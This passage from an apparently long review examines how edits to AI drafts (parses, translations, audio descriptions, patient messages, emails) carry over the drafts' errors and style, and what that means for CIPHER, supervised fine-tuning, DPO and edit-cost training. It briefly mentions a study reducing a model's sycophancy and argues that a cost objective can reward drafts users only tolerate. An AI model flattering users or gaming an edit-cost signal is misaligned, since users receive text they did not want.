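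The smaller gap, between 82.29 and 84.42, can't be explained the same way, because the people who corrected RBG's output had not seen Turbo's. The two parsers were trained on the same collection of sentences, and their outputs agreed on about 87% of words, so when a corrector left in a mistake that both had made, Turbo got credit for it too. A developer who tests a new assistant on texts that users edited from an older assistant's drafts could likewise overrate the new assistant wherever it shares the old one's tendencies.

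Some of this smaller gap may come from the human-based standard, which is also a corrected draft. The second student changed only about 5% of the first student's analyses and may have left in some of the first student's peculiarities, which would lower the score of any parser that did not share them. Berzak and colleagues attribute the gap to the parsers' shared output, but the design can't fully separate the two explanations.

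In total, Turbo's output differs from the human-based standard on 17.71% of words, but from the standard made by correcting that output on only 10.84%. The same output has nearly two-fifths fewer apparent errors when measured against the second standard.

These results show influence, which need not be harmful. Some words allow more than one reasonable analysis, and a corrector might sensibly accept whichever one is already there. To test whether this explained the results, the researchers had the fifth student, who had not worked on the sentence, rank the competing analyses without knowing where each came from. If the choice had been a matter of taste, the judges should have split about evenly. Depending on the kind of label, they preferred the human-based analysis to the one corrected from Turbo's output in 61% to 64% of disagreements, and to the one corrected from RBG's output in 57% to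 61%.

When a corrector had approved something that only one parser had proposed, the judges preferred the human-based analysis 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had proposed it, they did so only 52% to 58% of the time, so those approvals did little harm. Berzak and colleagues suggest having people correct only the parts on which several parsers agree and write the rest from scratch. That works for grammar because agreement between parsers is some evidence of correctness. But if two assistants both use question headings, that is no evidence that a particular user wants them.

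One might expect few of the draft's errors to survive under these conditions. The students had long experience, and to prevent passive approval, the form made them delete a mark on each line whose analysis they accepted. Changing a label took a few keystrokes, so effort is unlikely to explain much of the result. A person editing an email usually has neither the training nor a mark to delete on every line.

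People who correct the same draft also agree with one another more. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which annotators gave words the same part of speech 92.8% of the time when working from scratch, and 96.5% when correcting a program's output. The 1993 researchers saw this greater consistency as an advantage. Some of the increase may have come from the program preventing slips, but people also agree when they all leave in the same mistake.

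### Translation

Translators have corrected machine drafts for longer than most other writers, and call it *post-editing*. Edited translations are easier to compare with unaided text than other edited writing is, because different people can translate the same source with and without a draft. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) makes this comparison for news and subtitles in several language pairs, to find out whether edited translations have a recognisable character of their own even when they contain no mistakes.

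One of Toral's measures was variety of vocabulary, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Machine translation systems tend to choose the most common rendering of a word, which lowers variety. In all six comparisons, the edited translations were less varied than those written from scratch, and the raw machine output was less varied still. For subtitles translated from English into German, variety was 10.9% lower in the machine output than in the translations written from scratch, and 3.9% lower in the edited versions. For French, the differences were 6.0% and 1.2%. Editors closed about two-thirds of the gap in variety in German and four-fifths in French.

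These fractions are rough, partly because volunteers wrote the human translations of the subtitles while professionals did the editing, so some of the remaining difference may reflect differences between the two groups. Editing does not always close a gap. Toral measured the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. For the French subtitles, this share was 0.9% lower in the raw machine output than in the human translations, and 1.2% lower after editing.

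Earlier studies that Toral reviews found that edited translations had no more mistakes than unaided ones, and sometimes fewer. His own comparison is therefore a useful early demonstration that an editor can remove a draft's errors and still leave patterns that differ systematically from what people write unaided. Those patterns may be faint, though. In a 2017 study that he cites, translation students could not pick out the edited translations, and neither could a classifier using 55 features of the text. The machine translation systems in Toral's data are also old, so his percentages would probably differ for a current model.

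How many errors survive depends heavily on who edits the draft. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups correcting French translations of scientific abstracts about language technology. One group was 16 researchers in that field, whom the organisers encouraged to edit translations of their own papers. The other was four people from translation and linguistics, some of them students or teachers. Both groups received drafts from three commercial systems without knowing which system had produced which.

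The researchers marked the errors in the 24 abstracts that both the field experts and the translators had edited. The experts corrected 72% of about 350 errors in the machine drafts, changed 8% without fixing them, and left 19% unchanged. The translators corrected 54% of a similar number and left 37% unchanged. On a scale where a perfect translation scores 100, the drafts averaged 62, the translators' versions 78, and the experts' versions 87.

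The translators also made fewer changes than the experts, about 7 to 11 edits per 100 words compared with about 14 to 24, depending on the system. Minder and colleagues offer two explanations. Translators may have learned to make only necessary changes when post-editing, or they may not have known enough about the subject to see the errors. In either case, a system that used edit distance to judge its drafts would score them as better for the translators, even though the translators' final texts had more errors.

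The experts also replaced correct wording with other correct wording in 99 places, compared with 49 for the translators. These changes look like matters of taste, and it makes sense that people would make more of them in their own papers. But the experts also introduced 33 errors into correct text, and a system learning from their edits might wrongly infer preferences from those errors.

With only four translators, one unusual person could affect the comparison, and all the most serious errors in the edited texts came from a single abstract edited by one translator. Nobody translated the abstracts from scratch. An unaided translator might have made some of the same terminology mistakes, so the 37% of errors left uncorrected may overstate what the draft contributed.

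### Better and worse drafts

If better drafts need fewer changes, high retention may just be a sign of quality. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) varied the quality of the draft and kept the editing software the same. The 30 participants were new to writing *audio description*, the spoken narration that tells blind and low-vision audiences what is happening in a video. Each participant described one short video from scratch, edited good drafts for two others and edited poor drafts for another two. A model wrote the good drafts using professional guidelines and information about the earlier scenes. For the poor drafts, it was told only to describe the scene.

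Participants retained 93% of the good drafts and 67% of the poor ones, as measured by an index that weights the timing of each description as heavily as its wording. The index gives less weight to how the video pauses for a description and which voice reads it. A description rewritten in entirely different words would still count as at least 55% retained if its other settings were unchanged. The percentages therefore overstate how much of the text survived, but participants clearly kept more of the good drafts than of the poor ones. They also worked faster with good drafts, taking about 14 minutes compared with 31 for poor ones.

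Participants deleted 664 descriptions from the poor drafts, and 549 of these repeated information in the descriptions around them. A single video about neuroscience accounted for 423 of the deletions. Hardly anyone would want to keep such repetition, so a developer would learn little about participants' individual tastes from its removal.

Editors kept much of the good drafts, including mistakes. The draft for an origami video said to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. The neuroscience draft said a circle was around the centre of the neuron when it was around the centre of one part of the neuron, and 13 of 15 editors left that sentence alone. Editors were better at noticing conspicuous mistakes, such as a fold described as diagonal when it was horizontal.

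Omissions in a draft can also survive editing. A cooking video displayed an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, which both the good draft and the poor draft left out. Of the 16 people who described the video from scratch, 14 included it. Five of the eight who edited the good draft added it, but only one of the six who edited the poor draft did. Someone who would have mentioned the baking powder when writing from scratch may therefore accept a text without it, and a system learning from that text might conclude that they like less detail.

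Do and colleagues suggest that the many other corrections the poor draft needed took up the editors' attention. If so, obvious faults in a draft would not make users more alert to its less obvious ones. However, the groups were very small, and the researchers chose this instruction as an illustration after looking at the results.

Even participants' additions could repeat the draft's wording. One participant noticed that a draft for a scene from the film *Tangled* didn't mention that a character was hiding, and added a sentence saying so. The new sentence called her "the woman", as the draft had, although her name is Rapunzel.

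### Errors in medical drafts

The describers were beginners, and a wrong angle in an origami lesson does little harm. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages, starting each time from a machine-written draft. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed them before sending the replies (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The errors were either factual mistakes or omissions that could harm the patient (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025).

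Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty replies without any edits. If these ranges describe each of the four faulty replies separately, seven to nine physicians sent each reply unchanged, and at least four more edited it but left the error in. These physicians' edits did not guarantee that they had read a draft carefully and approved it, so a developer who assumes this from a lightly edited message could be wrong. In the study, 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

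Clinicians do catch many errors in other settings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This result may be better partly because misheard words often make no sense in the sentence, whereas a model's mistakes tend to be fluent. A clinician who has dictated a note also knows what it should contain. *For the record* warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page.

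Clinicians can also ignore the draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in a New York health system for most of a year and found that overall use of the drafted replies was 19.4%. Such low use limits what a developer can learn from the edits, since they cover only the drafts that someone thought worth using. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, every message came with a draft, so its rates may not apply to clinicians who can easily ignore a draft they distrust.

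### From errors to personal writing

An outsider can recognise an error that survives editing. For example, the video shows a turn of 90 degrees, and nobody editing the description wanted it to say 45. Experiments on correctness are therefore the clearest evidence that people keep things they would reject if they noticed them. Developers can also limit the resulting contamination more easily, because they can check a medical reply or a translation against its source before learning from it.

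The percentages from those experiments probably don't apply to facts in a personal letter. Someone writing to a friend knows where they met and what they quarrelled about, much as the scientists knew their own papers, and most would notice a mistake in the draft. Baumler and colleagues' participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of their drafts, even though the facts were invented. Omissions may be more likely to survive editing, because a writer who would have mentioned a holiday might not think of it while reading a complete and pleasant letter that leaves it out.

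Taste can't be checked against a video, and only the writer can say whether "cozy" is a word they would rather not use. Baumler and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, because their participants were trying to sound like themselves in the kinds of text where people most want to do so. Their finding that much of the machine's style remains is likely to hold for real letters and emails. It is harder to say how much of that style is unwelcome, since the writers were satisfied with it. Toral's translators had even less freedom because they had to follow a source text, and a missing synonym in a subtitle may not matter to anyone.

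Berzak and colleagues' result applies in a more limited way to users editing an assistant's draft. The size of the effect depends on two old parsers and a technical task, but the comparison did not require knowing the right answer in advance, only showing that similar people who started from different drafts produced different final versions. If one group of users receives draft emails that open with a pleasantry, another receives drafts that get straight to the point, and each group mostly keeps the opening it was given, then at least some of those openings are there because of the draft.

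## Inferring a written description of preferences from edits

To learn from a user's edits, Gao and colleagues have a language model compare the draft with the final text and describe the user's preference in a short phrase, such as "bullet points, informal". They then add the phrase to the instructions for later drafts. The alternative is to train a separate model's weights on each user's edits, which is expensive and may undo the safety properties that developers tested for before release.

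### The PRELUDE setting

PRELUDE, short for "Preference Learning from User's Direct Edits", repeats the cycle of drafting and editing over many rounds. In round *t*, the system infers a preference *f*ₜ for the user's new context and writes the draft *y*ₜ, which the user edits into *y*′ₜ. The cost of the round is the edit distance,

*c*ₜ = Δ(*y*ₜ, *y*′ₜ),

counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

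Gao and colleagues assume that users edit least when the system has inferred their preference correctly. They note that users may still make some edits, because the model may follow the preference badly or the user may edit inconsistently. The assumption is reasonable, but few edits don't prove that the system inferred the preference correctly, since users also leave in things they don't want.

### How CIPHER works

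CIPHER is Gao and colleagues' algorithm for this setting. It keeps a store of past contexts, each with an inferred preference, and goes through the following steps in every round:

1. It converts the new context into a vector (a list of numbers) and finds the *k* stored contexts with the most similar vectors.
2. It has the language model merge the preferences stored with those contexts into one phrase, *f*ₜ. If *k* is 1, it uses the stored phrase as it is.
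3. The language model writes a draft from the context and *f*ₜ.
4. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER calculates the edit distance *c*ₜ.
5. If *c*ₜ is greater than a tolerance δ, the language model infers a new preference from the draft and the final text. If *c*ₜ is at most δ, CIPHER takes *f*ₜ, the preference it has just used, as the preference for this round.
6. It adds the context's vector and the resulting preference to the store.

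The store starts empty, so the first draft follows no inferred preference. After that, CIPHER adds an entry every round and never deletes one. Each entry contains the vector and the phrase, but not the draft or the final text, so CIPHER cannot later check whether the texts supported the phrase.

Gao and colleagues print their prompt for inferring a new preference in an appendix. It contains the whole draft and the whole final text but doesn't mark what the user changed. The model has to state what the user's "edits and revision" show about their "generic preference" in style and formatting, using a short phrase that covers only widely used preferences.

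The prompt doesn't instruct the model to compare the two texts and ignore what they have in common, though the model could do this because it is given both. If the final text is full of bullet points, the model could easily include "bullet points" in its answer. The prompt also leaves out *f*ₜ, so nothing in it shows that the assistant used bullet points because of an earlier inference. The restriction to widely used preferences may make this error more likely, because bullet points are a more familiar preference than most personal habits.

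### The rule for small edits

Gao and colleagues treat small edits differently because a model asked to explain the edits will wrongly infer that the user has no preferences when the draft and the final text are nearly identical. For example, a user who likes bullet points will leave a good bulleted draft alone. Without this separate treatment, CIPHER would record that the user has no preferences.

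This is a good reason to skip the inference but not a reason to add an entry, since CIPHER could leave the store unchanged. Adding the entry helps when the preference is right, because it links the preference to one more context and makes it easier to find for similar tasks. When the preference is wrong, CIPHER records the same mistake again as though the user had confirmed it.

Gao and colleagues do not report the value of δ they used. If it is 0, the rule applies only to drafts that the user didn't edit. If it is higher, the rule also covers lightly edited drafts, and CIPHER learns nothing from those edits.

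Suppose a user likes short paragraphs, but CIPHER has stored "bullet points" for an earlier project update. Let *k* be 1 and δ be 10 tokens. The user asks for another update, CIPHER retrieves "bullet points", and the draft is a list.

The user would rather have paragraphs but is in a hurry, so they only correct a date and change "Dear Sam" to "Hi Sam". Because these edits come to only about four tokens, CIPHER stores "bullet points" for this update too. In the next round it has two entries for project updates, and the draft is a list again whichever one it retrieves. The draft probably also opens with "Dear Sam" again, because CIPHER didn't use the greeting edit, the only one that showed the user's taste.

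Suppose the user now has more time and rewrites the items in a warmer tone, changing 60 tokens but keeping the list. If the language model now infers "warm, informal tone", the new entry is free of the error, and the next update may be a letter in paragraphs. But the old entry is still in the store and will be retrieved whenever it is the closest match to a new context. If the model instead infers "warm, informal bullet points", the error is now in an entry based on the user's own revision, which makes it look better supported than before.

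CIPHER can therefore drop the error only after a large edit. A user who tolerates the list keeps getting lists, even though rewriting the text for some other reason might have stopped them.

When *k* is greater than 1, the copies also affect the merging. The merging prompt describes the retrieved phrases as preferences "successfully being used" in similar tasks and requests the most represented ones. If three of five retrieved entries are copies of one early guess, the merged description can reflect that guess instead of the two entries inferred from real edits. The word "successfully" is also misleading for an entry inferred after a large edit, since CIPHER stored it before any draft had used that preference.

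### What the experiments found

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. The summaries covered five kinds of document and the emails four, and within each task the kinds appeared equally often in mixed order. GPT-4 simulated a user with a different preference for each kind, such as news stories retold for young children and encyclopedia articles summarized in brief bullet points. CIPHER also used GPT-4 and was not told which kind of document it had received.

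One comparison system did not learn from the edits. Another inferred a single preference from the first five rounds and used it from then on, while a third repeatedly inferred a single preference from all the earlier edits. Two more each retrieved five past drafts with their final texts and put them directly in the prompt, and one of these also had the model state a preference before writing. An "oracle" system received the true preference every time.

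The table gives the total edit distance over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs. Accuracy is the share of rounds in which the inferred preference was closer to the true one than to the user's preferences for other kinds of document. Guessing would score 20% on summaries and 25% on emails. The names in brackets are the models that produced the vectors for retrieval.

| Method | Summaries: edit distance | Summaries: accuracy | Emails: edit distance | Emails: accuracy |
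|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | – | 31,103 | – |
| One preference from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 22% | 24,562 | 26% |
| One preference from all earlier rounds | 57,915 | 23% | 26,852 | 24% |
| Five past edits in the prompt (MPNet) | 38,560 | – | 32,405 | – |
| Five past edits, preference stated first (MPNet) | 40,747 | 23% | 24,292 | 30% |
| CIPHER, *k* = 1 (MPNet) | 33,926 | 52% | 10,781 | 44% |
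| CIPHER, *k* = 5 (MPNet) | 32,974 | 48% | 10,058 | 47% |
| CIPHER, *k* = 5 (BERT) | 35,811 | 48% | 8,391 | 36% |
| Oracle | 6,573 | 100% | 1,851 | 100% |

The best version of CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% on summaries and 73% on emails compared with no learning. On summaries, editing fell from about 241 tokens per round to 165, but it was only 33 with the oracle. CIPHER also processed fewer tokens than the two systems that put whole past edits in the prompt. With *k* = 5 and MPNet, it processed about 300,000 tokens over the 200 summaries, compared with 800,000 for the simpler of the two.

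The systems that used one preference for everything did worse on summaries than the system that learned nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that an inferred preference makes the drafts more specialised, so a wrong preference causes more editing than having none. But a wrong preference would hardly raise the edit distance if the user tolerated the faults in the draft instead of fixing them.

The email results also show that fewer edits don't always mean better inferences. The version of CIPHER with the least editing had the lowest accuracy of the three in the table, though with only three runs the difference may be due to chance. Only about 26% of the retrieved entries came from the right kind of document, roughly what random selection would give. Some of the reduction in editing may therefore have come from descriptions general enough to suit several kinds of email.

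Gao and colleagues examined CIPHER's failures on summaries and found that the most common was inferring an incomplete preference. The model often missed that the user wanted brief texts, short sentences, or a story told in the second person. The model can correct such an omission later, because the user has to make the same edit again, which gives it another chance to infer what was missing. But an unwanted addition that the user tolerates produces no further edits to learn from.

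The researchers also printed a few of the descriptions that CIPHER learned. In one case, the simulated user wanted research abstracts summarised like tweets, with emojis. The descriptions from rounds 20, 111 and 193 also include bullet points, which the true preference doesn't mention. This is what one would expect if the assistant put bullet points in its drafts and the user left them there. In a sample edit that started from an ordinary paragraph, the same user wrote its tweet without bullet points.

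The bullet points may also have come from entries for encyclopedia articles, where the user did want them. About a quarter of the entries that this version of CIPHER retrieved for summaries came from the wrong kind of document. Gao and colleagues do not say where the bullet points came from. Both explanations could be true, since CIPHER could have taken the style from the encyclopedia entries and then kept it because the user didn't object.

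Another error did disappear from the descriptions for encyclopedia articles. The one from round 19 mentions a question-and-answer style, the mistake in the hot dog example, but those from rounds 124 and 197 do not. This user wanted brief bullet points, which leave little room for questions, so it probably removed the questions. Errors that conflict with a user's stated preference may be much easier to unlearn than errors its instructions don't cover, but this is tentative because there are only three descriptions for each kind of document.

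Some of CIPHER's errors are not caused by drafts. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran it with four other language models and gave it texts that a simulated user had written independently, instead of edited drafts. On a five-point scale of similarity to the true preference, its descriptions averaged about 1.4, while the true preferences scored about 3.9. The researchers chose preferences unlike the models' default style, which probably made them harder to infer.

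### What the simulated user leaves out

GPT-4 simulates the user in two stages. It first receives the article, the draft and the user's preferred style, and judges whether the draft is good for someone who likes that style. If the answer is no, GPT-4 revises the draft to fit the style; otherwise the draft stays unchanged. Gao and colleagues added the yes-or-no check because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft, including those that already satisfied the preference.

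A person can edit in many ways that fall between these two responses. They may fix the greeting and leave the structure, or start carefully and lose patience halfway down the page. The simulated user has no reason to limit its edits, because rewriting a summary takes it no effort. In one of the printed examples, it turns a report of a diamond robbery into a story that begins "Once upon a time".

The small-edit rule relies on much better evidence in the simulation than it would with people, because when a simulated draft gets little or no editing, GPT-4 has usually compared it with the true preference and approved it. The writers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues left most of the model's paragraphs unedited, and CIPHER would have recorded every one of those as a confirmation.

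A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 80 of 100 drafts follow a right preference and 20 follow a wrong one. Suppose also that 72 of the 80 need at most a small edit. If a strict user lets 2 of the 20 wrong drafts pass, CIPHER stores 74 entries under the rule, and 2 of them (about 3%) are wrong. If a hurried user lets 12 pass, 12 of 84 entries (about 14%) are wrong.

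The simulated user can also be more dependent on the draft than a person would be. At the editing stage it sees only the draft and its preferred style, not the article, so it can't restore an important fact that the draft omits. It also has no facts of its own to add, doesn't reconsider its preferences, and doesn't need to use the text afterwards.

Gao and colleagues ran a small test with human editors. Three people reviewed 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from the oracle, without knowing which was which. They received a style to apply and were told to leave a summary alone if it already fitted that style. On average they made no changes to 60% of CIPHER's summaries and 76.7% of the oracle's, and the total edit distance was 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the oracle.

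People also had less to fix when the system knew the true preference, but they edited far less than GPT-4, the simulated user. If half of the 20 summaries were CIPHER's, a total of 211 tokens is about 21 per summary, whereas GPT-4 averaged 165. Part of the difference is that GPT-4's average includes early rounds, when CIPHER had learned little. Even so, the difference suggests that the rule for small edits would apply much more often with real users. The human editors were also following an assigned style, so we can't tell from this test what people would tolerate in their own emails.

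In a talk on the work, Gao and colleagues say that edits reflect the user's "authentic expectation and preference", but acknowledge that edits are implicit and open to different interpretations. CIPHER's rule is one interpretation, and the simulated user is a much easier test of it than a busy person would be.

### Letting the user read the description

The best defence of CIPHER is that users can read its mistakes, because it describes the preferences it infers in plain words. Gao and colleagues point out that a user can view and change an inferred preference, which nobody can do with a model's weights. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues make the same argument for their method, and add that a description is easier to work with than a collection of past examples.

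The user also has more reason to correct a description than a draft. Turning a list into paragraphs might take five minutes and improve one email, while deleting "bullet points" from a description takes a few seconds and could improve every later email. A person who tolerates a style in a draft might therefore remove it from the description, and the system would learn that they had only tolerated it.

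This works only if the user reads the description and recognises the mistake. The phrases are short and general, and someone who approves "concise, structured summaries" may not realise that this phrase is why the assistant writes everything as a list. The description is also a draft written by the assistant, and people may accept it for the same reasons they accept other drafts. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested whether users who see these descriptions correct them.

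CIPHER's store would also need an interface that makes users' corrections last. After 200 rounds it holds 200 entries, and the rule for small edits may have copied "bullet points" into dozens of them. A user who deletes the phrase from the description for today's email would see it return in the description for the next email, unless the software also removes the copies or lets the user's correction override them.

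## Training a model on edits

CIPHER adds a phrase to the language model's instructions without changing its weights. A developer with a large log of edits can instead use the log to change the weights. Misra and colleagues compare three methods for this, which researchers usually study separately. They point out that each edit provides an example of a text the user accepted, a preference between two texts, and a measure of how much work the user had to do. Each kind of evidence suits a different method. The choice of method affects what happens to retained features.

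### Three ways to learn from the same edit

Let *x* be the context, such as the article to summarise, and let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model writes the text *y* in that context. The developer starts from π_ref, the model that wrote the drafts, and adjusts its weights using a log of *n* edits to get a new model, π.

The simplest method is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the new model to imitate the final texts. It looks for the model that maximises

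(1/*n*) Σ log π(*y*′ᵢ | *x*ᵢ).

The draft *y* does not appear in this formula, so training treats a feature the user kept as if the user had typed it. If users leave question headings in 70 of 100 summaries, the new model learns to use them about 70% of the time. When users leave a draft unedited, the model trains on its own output. Baumler and colleagues found that even edited texts can stay closer to the model's style than to the writer's, in which case imitation would mostly teach the model its own style.

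*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, uses both texts. It assumes that the user prefers the final text to the draft and maximises

(1/*n*) Σ log σ( β log [π(*y*′ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π_ref(*y*′ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)] − β log [π(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π_ref(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)] ).

Each ratio compares the new model's probability of writing a text with the drafting model's. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β affects how far the new model moves from the drafting model. The formula rewards the new model for making the final text more likely relative to the draft.

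A feature the user keeps is in both the draft and the edited version, so DPO provides little signal about it. If the user changes nothing, the two terms are equal and the formula gives log σ(0) whatever the new model does. An unedited draft therefore has no effect on DPO training, whereas training by imitation would reinforce all of it. DPO is safer in this respect, but it does not remove the feature, because the new model starts with the drafting model's habits. It will probably keep using question headings until some user takes them out.

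The third method treats edit distance as a cost. The developer first trains a separate model, *f*, to predict from the context and the draft how much a user will edit, by minimising the average of (*f*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *c*ᵢ)², where *c*ᵢ is the edit distance in the log. The new model then learns to write drafts with a low predicted cost, by minimising the average of

*f*(*x*, *y*) + β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)].

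The second term penalises the model for moving away from the drafting model. In the full version, Misra and colleagues replace *f* with the highest cost still consistent with the log, so that the model doesn't learn to produce drafts whose cost is merely underestimated.

Because this method scores a draft by how little users change it, it treats a draft that a hurried user sent unchanged as ideal. It can even favour the worse of two drafts. Suppose that users change 5 tokens in a typical question-and-answer summary because they don't think it worth improving, and 30 in a typical prose summary because they can see how to make it very good. The model would learn to write question-and-answer summaries, even if all of those users preferred prose.

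Misra and colleagues did not measure what happens to retained features under any of the three methods, and they never ran the cost method because it was too hard to implement. The consequences described here follow from the formulas, and nobody has confirmed them in an experiment on edited prose.

### Words that both versions share

DPO is fully neutral toward the words shared by the draft and the final text only up to the first edit. A language model bases the probability of each word on the words before it. Until the first edit, those words are the same in both texts, so the probabilities cancel exactly. After it, the shared words follow different text, and their probabilities no longer cancel exactly.

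*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) analyzes DPO on two texts that differ by one word in the middle. In the paper's simplified model, one step of DPO barely changes the probability of the shared words before the difference, makes the preferred word more likely, and makes the shared words after it less likely. The result assumes that the language model already gives the shared ending at least as high a probability after the preferred word as after the rejected one.

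They then trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label short statements as positive or negative. Training made the correct response more likely when it was only the label. When the correct and incorrect responses both had the same few words after the label, training made the whole correct response less likely, and the drop was larger when the shared ending was longer.

Suppose a user changes "Dear Sam" to "Hi Sam" at the top of a long email and is delighted with the rest. Almost the whole email is a shared ending, so DPO might make it slightly less likely. If the user had changed the sign-off instead, almost the whole email would be a shared beginning, and its likelihood would stay the same. DPO can therefore treat a retained feature differently depending on whether it comes before or after an edit, regardless of whether the user likes it.

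Small edits can also weaken the training signal for DPO. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of structured records that differ in only a few labels and share nearly all their formatting. Their analysis shows that DPO can spread its adjustments over the formatting instead of concentrating them on the labels, and can make a correct label less likely. The problem may be milder in prose, because a change of tone usually affects many words while a label depends on only a few, except when the user makes only one or two changes.

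An obvious response is to leave the words that both versions share out of the calculation. *TD-DPO* (2026) reports a test of this on a model for dialogue about autism intervention, which was being trained to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Giving the shared words no weight, instead of the method's usual weighting, lowered the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark from 92.31 to 87.91 and made its responses longer and more repetitive. Shared words apparently help keep the text coherent during training, even when they are no evidence of which version is better.

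### The balance equation

To prove their results about imitation and DPO, Misra and colleagues need an assumption that connects what users do with what they want. Let *q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) be the probability that a user who receives the draft *y* ends with the text *y*′, and let π* be the ideal model. The assumption, which they call the *balance equation*, is

*q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y*′) = π*(*y*′ | *x*) / π*(*y* | *x*).

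If the ideal model is four times as likely to write one text as another, users who receive the worse text will edit it into the better one four times as often as users who receive the better text will make the opposite change.

In a simple example, a summary is either prose or questions and answers, and a user favours prose by 4 to 1. An ideal assistant would write prose 80% of the time. The system must infer this preference from how often the user converts each kind of draft into the other. The table shows three ways the user might edit, assuming 100 drafts of each kind.

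| How the user edits | Questions changed to prose | Prose changed to questions | Ratio | Prose among the final texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readily | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 to 1 | 65% |
| Half as often in both directions | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 to 1 | 57.5% |
| Readily, except that changing questions to prose is laborious | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The user in the first row turns 40 question-and-answer drafts into prose and 10 prose drafts into question-and-answer form. The ratio of the two rates gives the user's true preference. DPO can recover it from the log, which contains 40 comparisons where the user chose prose and 10 where the user rejected it. A model trained to imitate the final texts learns to write prose 65% of the time, because 130 of the 200 texts are prose.

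A general reluctance to edit doesn't change the ratio. Both rates are half as high for the user in the second row, so DPO would still find a preference of 4 to 1, though it would need more drafts to estimate it as precisely. Imitation does worse than before, because more of the final texts are drafts that the user didn't edit.

Edit rates misrepresent preferences when one change takes more effort than its opposite. Putting a question above each paragraph is quick, but turning a set of answers back into connected prose means rewriting the transitions. If that work lowers the first rate to 0.1, the user will seem not to care which form the summary takes, even though they prefer prose as strongly as before. A model trained with DPO would learn this false indifference even if the log were accurate.

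Such differences in effort are probably common. A user can delete an unwanted sentence in a second but may need several minutes to write a missing one. If users delete more often than they add only because deleting is easier, the balance equation will overestimate their preference for short texts.

There is a further difficulty in the definition of the ideal model. Misra and colleagues do not define it by the user's latent preference. They define it by

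π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) e^(−*c*(*x*, *y*)/β),

where *c*(*x*, *y*) is the average edit distance for that draft. In other words, the ideal model is the drafting model with its habits shifted towards drafts that users edit less. If users never change some habit of the drafting model, this definition gives no reason to change it either.

Suppose the third user in the table changes the same number of words in either conversion. The user makes each conversion equally often, so both kinds of draft need the same amount of editing on average. By this definition, the ideal model therefore writes half of each kind, as the drafting model does. The balance equation and the results that depend on it now hold exactly, but the results describe progress towards a model that is wrong about the user.

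### What the theorems guarantee

Misra and colleagues add a second assumption, that the user has a probability of at least γ of arriving at the best text, whatever draft they receive. They prove from the two assumptions that editing brings texts closer to the ideal. If the drafts are a distance *D* from the ideal, the final texts are at most (1 − γ)*D* from it.

Distance here means *total variation*, which in the example is the difference in the proportion of prose. For the user in the first row, 50% of the drafts are prose and the ideal is 80%, so the drafts are 30 percentage points from the ideal. The final texts are 15 points away. The user turns questions into prose with probability 0.4 and leaves prose as prose with probability 0.9, so γ is 0.4 and the result guarantees that the final texts are at most 18 points from the ideal.

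A model that imitates the final texts learns to reproduce whatever distance from the ideal remains after users' edits. The theorem for supervised fine-tuning bounds the model's error by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the log of edits grows. The second is at most proportional to (1 − γ)*D*, and more data does not reduce it. It is larger when the drafts start further from the ideal and when users' corrections are weaker.

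For example, suppose the drafting model writes prose only 10% of the time, and the user edits as in the first row. Of 1,000 drafts, 900 have questions. The user turns 360 of these into prose and leaves 90 of the 100 prose drafts as prose. The final texts are therefore 45% prose, and a model that imitates them perfectly will write prose 45% of the time, although the user wants it 80% of the time. Collecting more drafts in the same way would not change the 45%.

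The theorem for DPO has no such leftover term. In the same log, prose wins 360 comparisons and loses 10, a ratio of 36 to 1. DPO measures change relative to the drafting model, which wrote prose and questions in a ratio of 1 to 9. Multiplying the two ratios (with β set to 1) gives 4 to 1, the user's actual preference, despite the skew in the drafts.

This correction for the draft is the best theoretical reason to prefer DPO, but it relies on the balance equation. If changing questions to prose is laborious and the rate of those edits falls to 0.1, the comparisons are 90 to 10, and the same calculation gives a ratio of 1 to 1. The theorem also requires the drafts to cover enough of the alternatives. With 100 drafts instead of 1,000, the user would change about one prose draft into questions, so one edit more or less would change the estimate greatly. If the drafting model never wrote prose,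 the ratio could not be calculated.

The theorem for the cost method assumes that the drafts include enough of what the ideal model would write and that the edit cost is simple to predict. It doesn't need the balance equation, or any assumption about why people edit, because it guarantees only a low edit cost. A model could achieve that by writing drafts that users put up with.

### Strong and weak simulated users

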